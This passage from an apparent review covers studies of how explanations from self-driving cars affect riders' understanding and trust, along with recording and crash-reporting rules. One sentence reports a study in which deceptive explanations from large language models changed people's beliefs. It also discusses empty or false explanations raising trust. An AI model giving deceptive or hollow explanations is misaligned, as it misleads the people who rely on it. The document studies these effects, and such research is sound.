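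Asking riders to predict what the car will do tests their understanding directly, because they have to apply the explanation to a situation it doesn't describe. Prediction shows the most about a person's mental model, their working idea of how the car behaves. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking for a confidence rating and a written reason with each prediction. The reason matters because two riders might both predict that the car will stop, one because they think it stops for people and the other because they think it always stops near vans. Researchers should also be able to justify their choice of test scenes. They have to score predictions against what the car actually does, even if a sensible human driver would do something else.

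No single test is enough to show whether someone understands a system. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do, and other research in which people controlled a simulated factory process well while misunderstanding how it worked.

### What 17 people asked a simulated car

Molaei and colleagues began by finding out what riders would want to know. They brought 17 people with US driving licences into a laboratory and showed each six 30-second videos filmed through a windscreen. Two videos contained a crash, two a near-crash and two neither. The participants believed they were watching a self-driving car and could type questions to it after each video. A researcher secretly typed the replies, using experts' notes on the video, and answered "I don't know" when the notes didn't help.

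The participants asked more than 300 questions, which the researchers sorted by what people wanted to know.

| Purpose of the question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing trust after something went wrong | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| Learning what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| Checking a theory about what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
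| Challenging the car's decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
| Finding out where the car was and what state it was in | 15.5% | "Are your sensors working?" |

An explainer that only gives reasons for the car's actions would leave many of these questions unanswered. After a crash, people wanted to know whether anyone was hurt, whether the car could continue and whether it had recorded the other vehicle's number plate. Almost a quarter of the questions were about the car's general abilities, which an explanation of a single stop cannot cover.

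People rarely used the words "why not" or "what if", but some of their questions named an alternative. One person asked whether the car could have moved into the right lane instead of the centre one. On average, participants asked three or four follow-up questions for each main question. They had few or no questions about the uneventful videos, which supports the advice to save explanations for surprises.

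Some questions came from the study's set-up. Participants were watching videos, so they had to ask whether there had been a collision, which a passenger would have felt. The cars in the videos also had human drivers, so the researcher had to present the human mistakes in the experts' notes as the car's. One participant demanded to know why "server communication" took priority over what was happening outside, probably because the notes described a distracted driver. The questions are good evidence of what people want to ask, but the answers did not give a real self-driving car's reasons.

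### Text, answers or both

In their second experiment, Molaei and colleagues tested whether explanations helped. They randomly assigned 83 new participants to four groups and showed everyone six videos, three of crashes and three of near-crashes. One group got no explanation. Another read a fixed text, the experts' account of the video rewritten as if the car were telling it. A third could question a chatbot built on an OpenAI language model that had the experts' notes. The fourth read the text and could then question the chatbot. After each video, everyone took a multiple-choice quiz on what had happened.

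| Group | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 56.74 |
| Answers to questions | 58.33 |
| Fixed text | 65.07 |
| Fixed text and answers | 65.07 |

People who got both the text and answers scored significantly higher than people who got no explanation or only answers. But people who got only the text had the same median score as those who got both, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. This suggests that the text improved people's understanding of the videos and that the interaction added little or nothing, although Molaei and colleagues credit "interactive text-based explanations" with the improvement in their abstract.

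The main problem was that people asked too few questions about the events in the videos, not that the chatbot answered them wrongly. Its accuracy on those questions averaged 95%. The group with only the chatbot asked 346 questions, and 42% were directly about what had happened. The rest were mostly about self-driving cars in general, which the chatbot answered correctly only 60.6% of the time.

This could be a problem for any car that explains itself only when asked, because riders may not know what they have missed. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, also reports mixed results on whether interactive explanations improve understanding. Yet *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study in which non-experts said they would prefer a conversation to a fixed explanation. Both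 findings fit Hamid and colleagues' advice that the car speak briefly first and give details on request.

The quiz favoured the groups given the text, because Molaei and colleagues based both the text and the correct answers on the same notes. The text mentioned details such as whether the car was at fault and whether an airbag had gone off. The higher scores show that people took in and remembered some of what they read, but nobody had to predict what the car would do next. Judging by the statistics, the researchers also appear to have analysed only 74 of the 83 people.

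At the end, everyone took a second quiz with 26 questions about AI in self-driving cars. The group with text and answers had a median of 68, compared with 64 in each of the other groups, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Every participant wrongly answered that self-driving cars can't recognise a stopped vehicle ahead. Six videos of crashes and near-crashes had probably given them a low opinion of what such cars can detect, and the explanations didn't correct it.

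### Predicting a car from its rules

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, did ask people to predict. Their simulated car drove on a three-lane highway according to a policy, a set of rules that determines what it does in each situation. They explained the whole policy instead of a single action, and each participant saw it in one of four formats:

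- a diagram of a decision tree
- a paragraph of text generated from the tree
- a simplified version of the text, with indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

The car really did follow these rules, so all four explanations were faithful and differed only in presentation.

The researchers recruited 231 people online. Each first watched a one-minute video in which the car either crashed or reached a finish line. They then watched four eight-second clips, chose what the car would do next from five options, and rated their confidence. Finally, they made the same predictions again with the explanation in front of them. One of the measures combined accuracy and confidence:

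score = Σ *c*(after) × *δ*(after) − Σ *c*(before) × *δ*(before)

Here *δ* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* runs from 0.2 for "not confident" to 1 for "extremely confident". Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.8 and then right with a confidence of 0.6 would gain 0.6 − (−0.8) = 1.4 on that question. A confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. This is sensible because a rider who is confidently wrong about a car is less likely to be careful.

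The decision tree helped people most. After adjusting for how well people had predicted without an explanation, those with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than those with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than those with the basic text. But participants rated the simplified text the most useful, significantly above the tree and the program.

Decision trees came out ahead overall, but among people with little computer science experience, the simplified text did relatively better on the prediction score than the tree or the program. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience, so this exception could apply to most of the sample and probably to most riders. This makes it hard to recommend decision trees to the public.

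Everyone received an explanation before making the second set of predictions, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the clips twice. Any such effect applies equally to all four formats, so they can still be compared with each other. People who had watched the car crash felt less positive about it but predicted its behaviour just as well, so here too, people's feelings about the car did not reflect how well they understood it.

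A rider could hardly study a decision tree during a four-second stop. The experiment is more relevant to material people read before a ride, or to training safety drivers, who have time to learn the rules and a reason to remember them.

### An invented prediction test

Suppose researchers show 200 people a recording of the stop in the invented scene, filmed from a seat where the van hides the pedestrian. They randomly choose 100 people to hear "The car is braking because a pedestrian stepped out." The other 100 hear no explanation. Everyone then sees the car approaching another parked van, with nobody near it, and predicts whether the car will stop or drive past. The researchers have run the car's software on this second scene and know that the car drives past.

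Without the explanation, 54 people answer correctly. With it, 72 do. The calculation for the difference is:

difference = 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.18

standard error = √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 100 + 0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.067

95% interval = 0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.067 ≈ 0.05 to 0.31

The explanation raised the share of correct answers by 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 31. Since the interval doesn't include zero, chance alone is unlikely to have caused the improvement. The best estimate is one extra correct answer for every five or six people who hear the explanation, but the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

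A score of 72% can overstate how many people understood, because some may have guessed correctly. If people who don't know the answer pick each of the two options half the time, then 44 of the 100 people knew it and 28 of the other 56 guessed correctly. By the same reasoning, only 8 people in the group without an explanation knew the answer.

The test also can't show that the explanation was true. A false explanation, such as "The car is braking because a dog ran out," might produce just as many correct answers, because people could still infer from it that the van wasn't the cause. And one question about a parked van doesn't show whether people could predict what the car would do for a cyclist or a red light.

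With only 25 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −8 to 44 points, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the explanation had no effect or did harm. Asking each person eight questions would cover more situations, but 800 answers from 100 people are less informative than one answer each from 800 people, because someone who misunderstands the car will probably get several questions wrong.

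### Common faults in the design

Several weaknesses recur in studies of how people understand explanations:

- **Students and drivers as participants.** Koo and colleagues tested university students, and Gao and colleagues recruited young drivers on a campus. Molaei and colleagues had an older group, with about 60% aged 51 or over, but everyone had a driving licence. Many riders don't drive. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested 96 people on explanations of how software reads handwritten digits. People judged the explanations very differently when the digits were in an unfamiliar script, so results from drivers may not apply to people who have never driven.
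- **Videos instead of rides.** A person watching a video can't feel the car brake, look out of the side window or come to any harm. They also watch the road because the researcher has asked them to, while a real rider may be reading a message when the car stops.
- **No control explanation.** If one group hears a sentence and the other hears nothing, the sentence may help just by drawing attention to the road. A better control is a sentence of similar length that gives no reason, such as "The car is slowing down and will continue shortly." Kenny and colleagues used a control of this kind in their online study.
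- **Questions that the explanation has already answered.** These test memory, as much of the quiz by Molaei and colleagues did.
- **Questions that common sense can answer.** Almost anyone would predict that a car will stop at a red light. Scenes in which the car behaves differently from a human driver are a better test of whether people have learned anything about the car.
- **Testing only once, straight after the explanation.** A rider may need to remember what they learned on their next trip, which could be weeks later.

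## Testing whether trust fits the car's reliability

A rider who can predict what a car will do still has to decide how far to rely on it. Researchers often use Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goal" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable (quoted in *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues, 2019). A rider's trust is calibrated if it is high where the car is reliable and low where it isn't.

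### Why more trust is not the goal

Organisations often treat an increase in trust as a success in itself. For example, an advice page on automated taxis from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) suggests working with reputable organisations to "enhance dispositional trust by association". A partnership with a well-known carmaker might well make people trust a taxi more, but it wouldn't show them how well the taxi drives.

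Both too much trust and too little can do harm. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) defines overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's abilities, and links it to people relying on automation beyond its limits. For example, an overtrusting rider might sit quietly while the car drives into a construction closure. Distrust leads people to give up the benefits of a system that works. A distrustful rider might also ask the car to pull over on a freeway, where stopping could be more dangerous than continuing.

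Even accurate information can lead people to trust a system too much. In the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, two groups totaling 90 drivers learned about a system that steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. Both groups received accurate information, but one group's presentation stressed the system's features and convenience, according to AAA's *Focusing on car capabilities can create overconfidence*. Drivers in that group were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly switched itself off. An explainer that mentions only what the car has detected correctly could mislead riders in the same way, even if every statement in it is true.

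### Stated trust, willingness to ride and behaviour

People can say they trust a car, be willing to ride in it, or behave as if they trust it, and these don't always go together. Someone who distrusts robotaxis may still take one because it is the only ride home at night. Another rider may give the car the highest rating for trust but watch the road for the whole trip.

Most researchers ask people to rate their trust, which is easy but depends on memory and on how people read the question. *When Three Share the Ride* also recorded when trust fell during the ride, which a questionnaire afterward would not have shown. It asked 36 people aged 18 to 30, riding in a virtual-reality car in groups of three, to hold down a trigger whenever they lost trust. On automated drives, they held it for 5.57% of a routine trip but only 2.51% of a trip with a roadblock and an overturned car.

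The longer people held the trigger, the less trust they reported afterwards. The correlation was −0.41, so each measure accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other. The paper states that this correlation covers only automated drives, but 36 people with two such drives each would give 72 pairs of scores, and the published statistics imply 120. Including the passengers' scores from the drives with a human at the wheel would give 120, so the correlation for automated drives alone may be different.

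Holding the trigger did not affect the car, so it was more like giving a running opinion than making a decision. Asking a real car to stop is stronger evidence of lost trust because stopping delays the rider. But some riders will be too embarrassed to ask, or won't know they can, so a lack of requests doesn't prove riders trust the car.

### What a rider without controls can decide

Most research on calibrated trust is about drivers who have to take over when the automation fails. A robotaxi rider can't take over, so calibrated trust is of no use to them at some moments, such as the sudden stop in the invented scene, when nothing they believe will change what the car does.

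Even when a self-driving car has no controls for riders, they still choose whether to get in and whether to ask it to stop. They may also have to decide whether to ride in heavy rain or send a child or an elderly parent alone. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* describes trust in a self-driving car as willingness to rely on it despite a limited ability to check or control it. By that definition, having no controls makes it more important that riders' trust fits the car's reliability when they choose a ride, because they can do little about a bad choice later.

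Blind and low-vision participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* described relying on taxi drivers, support workers and strangers. One said, "We hand over trust to somebody else every day," and thought that sighted people would find it harder.

A moment-by-moment signal of the car's reliability is therefore less useful to riders than to drivers. Riders would benefit more from knowing which trips and conditions the car handles badly, and when to ask for help.

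### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a rider faces 100 situations and in each can let the car carry on or ask it to pull over. The car would handle 90 of them and fail in 10.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the car when it would cope | 81 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Relies on the car when it would fail | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Unnecessary requests to stop | 9 | 2 |
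| Failures caught | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 81 + 6 = 87 | 88 + 2 = 90 |

The explanations have brought the rider close to blind trust, and the rider now catches 2 failures instead of 6. A company could still truthfully report that its explanations raised the number of correct decisions from 87 to 90, but a rider who always relied on the car would also be right 90 times.

Comparing the rider's average reliance with the car's reliability would not reveal the problem either. The rider relied on the car 85 times without explanations and 96 times with them. The first figure is 5 below the 90 situations the car could handle and the second is 6 above, so the two look about equally well calibrated. To see the difference, we have to ask how well the rider tells good situations from bad ones:

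without explanations: 81/90 − 4/10 = 90% − 40% = 50 points

with explanations: 88/90 − 8/10 ≈ 98% − 80% = 18 points

Whether the explanations did harm depends on how much worse a missed failure is than an unnecessary stop. If it is *k* times as bad, the total harm, counted in unnecessary stops, is 9 + 4*k* without explanations and 2 + 8*k* with them, so the explanations do more harm than good when *k* is above 1.75. If the typical failure is a wrong turn, they might be worth having. If it is a collision, *k* is far above 1.75 and the rider was better off without them.

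Real robotaxis fail much less often than one time in ten, which makes the share of correct decisions even less informative. If a car failed once in 10,000 situations, a rider who always trusted it would be right 99.99% of the time. Researchers testing calibration therefore have to include many more failures than a rider would normally meet, and report separately how many of them people caught.

### Identical driving with wrong explanations

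Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how trust changes when a car drives well but explains itself badly. They made simulator videos of 27 scenes, each 10 to 30 seconds long, including a pedestrian jumping into the road and an object falling off a vehicle ahead. They later dropped three scenes because the driving was not perfect. The 232 participants took part online. Each watched nine scenes three times, with identical driving but a different explanation, which appeared on the dashboard and played aloud:

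- **Accurate:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- **Wrong action and reason:** "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control themselves.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
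|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All the differences between the three versions were statistically significant, and the pattern was similar in every scene. When the car gave the wrong action, confidence fell by about another half point if that action would have caused a crash. Participants also rated the explanations' accuracy as more important to their choice than the car's driving ability, but two thirds of the explanations they heard were wrong, which must have drawn attention to them.

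Participants were reasonably satisfied with the accurate explanations, yet afterwards they chose to rely on the car only 37% of the time. Their general trust in self-driving cars did not change significantly between the start and the end of the study, though they felt they understood the cars' decisions less.

Participants had an average age of 23.6, 73.7% were women, and many were students earning course credit. This matters more for the average ratings than for the differences between versions, because everyone saw all three versions. The comfort rating of 4.59 is not a good estimate of how comfortable the public would be. Seeing each scene three times could also have exaggerated the differences, since participants could work out that only the explanation was changing. Every version included an explanation, so the study can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

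### Whether the loss of confidence was a mistake

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the car's driving fell from 5.16 to 3.68, because the driving was the same in every version and always correct. If people should judge driving only by how the car moves, the drop was a mistake.

But a safe stop in a short video is weak evidence of good driving, because even a fairly poor car would usually manage it. Mislabeling a pedestrian could be much stronger evidence of poor perception. Suppose a rider thinks a car is equally likely to have good or poor perception, and the two kinds of car behave according to the following numbers, which are also invented.

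| | Good perception | Poor perception |
|---|---|---|
| Stops safely for a pedestrian | 99.9% | 99% |
| Calls the pedestrian a cyclist | 2% | 20% |

After one safe stop, the probability that the car has good perception rises from 50% to only 50.2%. If the car also calls the pedestrian a cyclist, the probability falls to about 9%:

(0.999 × 0.02) ÷ (0.999 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 0.09

On these assumptions, a rider who has seen the same flawless stop twice should still trust the car less after the wrong explanation. Better evidence about the driving, such as a record of a million trips, would justify ignoring that explanation.

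The inference also depends on where the explanation came from. If it came from the object list that the planner used, the wrong word shows an error in perception. If a separate language model guessed it from the video, the error might show only that the language model is bad at describing streets. In the example, if that model misnamed pedestrians equally often in both kinds of car, the probability would stay at 50.2%. A rider usually can't tell which system produced the explanation, so some loss of confidence is reasonable.

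It is harder to justify the further drop to 2.84 when the car also said it was merging but was only slowing down. The car's software doesn't need cameras to report the commands it sends to the brakes, so this error suggests a broken link between the explainer and the planner more than poor perception. It might also mean that the planner chose to merge and another part of the software overruled it, which would be alarming. Participants lost more confidence when the stated action would have caused a crash, as you would expect if they believed the car really planned to do it.

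So people had good reason to lose some confidence, but the study can't show whether they lost the right amount, because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and the simulated car had no perception errors for the explanations to reveal. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found a clearer mistake in an image-classification task, where people who saw weak explanations significantly underestimated the system's accuracy even though they had used it and seen how accurate it was.

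Kaufman and colleagues suggest showing separate indicators for explanation quality and driving quality, so that riders don't confuse them. They warn that this could mislead people if the explanation and driving systems are connected. Before a company reassures riders that a wrong explanation doesn't affect the driving, its engineers should check that this is true.

### Empty explanations

Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study could often tell when an explanation was wrong, but it is harder to notice when an explanation contains no information. Psychologists call this a placebic explanation, after the placebo pill. In a library experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a copying machine. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the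 reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

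| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With ten people in each group, the difference in salads could easily be due to chance. The empty explanations also had some content, since they promised the best result from the recommended meal, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The difference in stated trust is harder to dismiss. Everyone in the study had a background in IT, so technical knowledge evidently did not prevent the empty explanations from affecting their trust.

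In a newer experiment, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) asked people to judge how large a prediction's error was. Some read an AI-written explanation of that prediction, and others read a cleverer placebo, an AI-written explanation of a different prediction.

| | No written explanation | Real explanation | Explanation of another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| Average confidence | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

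Neither text significantly improved accuracy, but confidence rose slightly with both. The increase was significant with the real explanation and almost significant with the swapped one, and the difference between the two was not significant.

These results suggest that an empty reassurance such as "The car is keeping you safe" could raise a rider's trust. However, a meal plan is a low-stakes choice, and other studies have found the opposite effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers, and gave some participants plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's prediction. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation. Most participants went with their own intuition.

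But Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The results may differ because people have opinions about songs and can tell when a reason sounds silly. If so, a false or empty explanation in a car would be most persuasive when the rider can't see the cause, as when the van hides the pedestrian.

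Performance tests can separate real explanations from empty, or "placebic", ones even when trust ratings can't. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that people solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones. Researchers testing a car's explanations can easily make placebic ones by swapping explanations between scenes.

### When explanations increase overreliance

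Explanations can make people follow a system when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) argues that earlier studies missed this because they used AI that was much more accurate than people. Anything that made people follow such a system more often would improve their results, as in the worked example. In the paper's own experiments, where the AI and people were similarly accurate, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations, even incorrect ones.

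The reason may be that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study that concluded this. When the AI in that study was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *From Overtrust to Distrust* cites a similar result from driving, in which Helldin and colleagues showed drivers how uncertain the car was. These drivers took over faster but trusted the car less, so a company that judged the display by its trust ratings would have rejected it.

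Other researchers have found explanations that reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh whether checking an explanation is worth the effort. When checking is easier than doing the task themselves, they check and catch more of the AI's mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with an AI. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between the person's answer and the AI's by 12%.

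Explanations are more useful for matching trust to reliability if riders can check them at a glance. A sighted rider can check "Stopping for the pedestrian on the left" by looking left, but "Stopping for safety" gives them nothing to look for. However, a car can detect someone correctly and still plan badly, as in Kenny and colleagues' trial, and a blind rider can't make this check.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on combining human and AI judgement, reports that contrastive explanations reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Telling riders why the car might have been wrong to stop could help them notice real failures, but it could also lead them to ask for help when nothing is wrong. The worked example shows how to decide whether such an explanation is worth using, by counting both kinds of mistake and weighting each by how serious it is.

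### Measuring calibration directly

To measure calibration, researchers need both a measure of people's trust and a record of how well the system performed. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges this, but its study had no record of performance, so the researchers asked people whether they thought their trust was well matched to the system. People can misjudge this, just as they can misjudge how well they understand a car.

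In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) compared people's trust in an AI with a known record of its right and wrong answers, though in medicine. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's verdicts on 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each set of pictures included every type of right and wrong answer, so the researchers could calculate the gap between a person's trust and the accuracy of the answers they had seen. Warning people about the system's limitations had only a small and inconsistent effect on this gap, and trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants' ratings of their trust in a verdict, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy were also closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so asking riders all three questions might reveal little more than asking one.

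*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) measured trust and behaviour separately. Forty drivers used a simulated car that let them watch videos but could require them to take over. They rated their trust eight times during each 15-minute drive. In heavy rain, with a car that drifted slightly towards the lane markings, they sensibly trusted it less, watched the road more and took over more often. On another drive, the car swerved into the next lane. Trust fell at once but later recovered completely, and drivers stopped watching the road so closely as soon as the swerving ended.

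It is hard to say whether this recovery was justified. Full trust was reasonable only if the fault had gone, and nobody had told the drivers whether it could return. An explanation of why the car swerved, and whether it could do so again, might have helped them match their trust to the car's reliability, although it could have lowered that trust.

Several recent studies have tested displays that might help:

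- *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, a 2026 simulator study of 20 drivers, found that they made more correct decisions about taking over when the car's displayed confidence matched its real reliability.
- Gao, Chen and colleagues, in *Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context*, found that drivers' trust followed the level of risk only when a panel showed what the car perceived and predicted.
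- *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) found that drivers switched off the automation less often when the car shared its awareness of the situation, and were no slower to take over when they had to.

The confidence display has the best evidence for matching trust to the car's reliability, because the researchers counted correct decisions. Switching off the automation less often is an improvement only if the interventions drivers gave up were unnecessary.

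High trust has a drawback even when the system is good. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), a more reliable car earned more trust, but its users were less aware of what was happening around them. They also trusted the car more when it raised a false alarm than when it missed something. That would be reasonable if misses were more dangerous, so two cars with the same error rate may deserve different levels of trust.

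Riders have received less attention than drivers. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch driving videos from a passenger's view twice a day for three days. Coloured overlays marked pedestrians and vehicles, sometimes wrongly. Trust rose despite the visible mistakes, whereas Kaufman and colleagues found that it fell after wrong explanations. Repeated trips without an accident may have outweighed the errors. But separate software added the overlays to the videos, so there was no real self-driving system whose reliability the viewers' trust could match.

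A better test for riders would put them in a simulator with a button that makes the car pull over. The car would handle most situations but fail in some that the researchers had chosen in advance. One group would hear faithful explanations, another would hear explanations taken from other scenes, and a third would hear none. The researchers would count unnecessary stops and missed failures in each group, then ask riders which trips they would be willing to take. If riders who heard faithful explanations caught no more failures than those who heard mismatched ones, the explanations would not have helped them judge when to trust the car, even if they had raised trust overall.

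## Explaining driving to regulators and the public

Regulators and the public have to judge a whole fleet or a serious incident, usually without having been in the car, so they need more than the short sentence that satisfies a rider. Omeiza argues that explanations can help investigators if they are comprehensive and guaranteed to be correct and faithful. In practice, that requires a complete record of the event, a statement of how certain each conclusion is, and a way to check the explanation against the car's data.

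An authority that asks for an explanation may also expect faults to be corrected. Omeiza and colleagues draw on Mulgan's description of accountability, in which one side asks for answers and corrections, and the other responds and accepts responsibility if necessary. A rider who hears that the car braked for a pedestrian may ask nothing more, but a regulator may want to know who will fix any fault, and by when.

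### What the law requires in late 2026

Most rules for self-driving cars require data, reports or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). They rarely require anyone to explain a car's actions in words.

| Rule | What it requires | Explanation in words? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160 | A record of speed, braking and similar data around a crash | No |
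| UN Regulation 157 | A log of when automated driving starts, stops or hands over | No, only coded events |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | A safety case, data storage, monitoring and incident reports | To authorities, but not to riders |
| US crash-reporting order | Crash reports with a written narrative | An account of the crash, not necessarily the software's reasons |
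| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Great Britain) | Authorisation, and truthful safety information | Not as a separate safety principle in the current draft |
| GDPR (EU) | Information about certain automated decisions about people | Yes, but probably not about braking |
| AI Act (EU) | Few direct duties for cars that need type approval | No |

### UN rules on recording and safety cases

UN rules already cover two kinds of recorder. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists Regulation 160 for event data recorders, Regulation 169 for those in heavy vehicles, and Regulation 157 for data storage in automated driving. An event data recorder saves measurements such as speed and braking in the seconds around a crash. Regulation 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane, and the log shows when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency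 manoeuvre. In the invented scene, these records could show that the car was driving itself and when it braked, but not that it braked for a pedestrian.

TRL, a British transport research organisation, says stored data can help settle whether the human or the system was driving, and whether the system followed the right procedure. It adds that choosing which data to store is a challenge, because the record must make it possible to understand near misses and emergency manoeuvres as well as collisions.

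A 2026 proposal to amend the draft of a new UN regulation made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car travelling at 8 m/s would cover 56 m in the first seven seconds. An investigator could use the images to check whether a pedestrian was there, but would still need the object list to find out whether the perception system had detected the pedestrian. The drafters changed the recording requirements again in June, so the adopted version may differ.

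The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted that regulation, No. 185, on 24 June 2026, along with a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor how the cars perform on the road.

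*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists the events that manufacturers must report, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the conditions for which the system was designed. Some events need a follow-up report within 30 days, and manufacturers must also submit safety data every year. If a car entered a construction closure, the manufacturer might have to report it even if the car hit nothing, provided that closures were outside its design conditions.

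The framework also assumes that a car's software does not learn and change its behaviour while driving. Investigators can therefore rerun the same version on the recorded data without wondering whether it has since learned to behave differently.

A safety case explains why a fleet is safe enough, not why one car stopped, so a manufacturer could have an excellent safety case and still have no way to answer a rider's question. None of the requirements that Sandhu and colleagues summarise concerns giving riders or bystanders a reason for the car's actions.

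The two texts also differ in legal force. Regulation 185 is binding in places where authorities approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. The global technical regulation is a shared standard that the United States, Canada and China must each turn into domestic rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that a country that finds it cannot adopt such a regulation only has to notify the forum and explain why. Sandhu and colleagues expected broader implementation in 2027, so the June vote does not yet require a robotaxi in San Francisco to comply.

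### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, requires American companies to report crashes if their automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A company has five days to report such a crash if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, an air bag inflated, or a tow truck removed a vehicle. For self-driving cars, companies include less serious crashes in a monthly report, usually if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

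The company must update its five-day reports when it learns something materially new about certain items, including the written narrative and how the car was moving before the crash. A late, incomplete or untruthful answer can cost the company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Of everything the order requires, the narrative is the closest to an explanation. But a company could write "The vehicle braked and made contact with a pedestrian" without stating what the perception system had detected or why the planner chose its path. NHTSA describes the reports as basic information for identifying crashes that need follow-up, so it may ask more detailed questions later.

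The invented stop would not lead to a report, because the car touched nobody. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anything would not lead to one either. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents, but it has to hear about them some other way, such as from a video or a complaint.

Companies can also ask to keep three items confidential: the version of the software, whether the car was within its design conditions, and the narrative. For the narrative, they have to put brackets around the words they want to hide, and NHTSA can refuse. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. This seems right for what the car did and detected. A company may have a better case for hiding how its planner calculates a score.

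Consumer Reports also points out that a company has to report a crash only if it hears about it. Its example is BlueCruise, a Ford system that assists a human driver. Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks afterwards, and of another after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford was collecting data from its cars, but for other purposes. A robotaxi company watches its fleet more closely, but someone still has to look for the crash in the data before the recording can help a regulator.

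In 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to go on collecting the reports for three more years.

### Truthful information under British law

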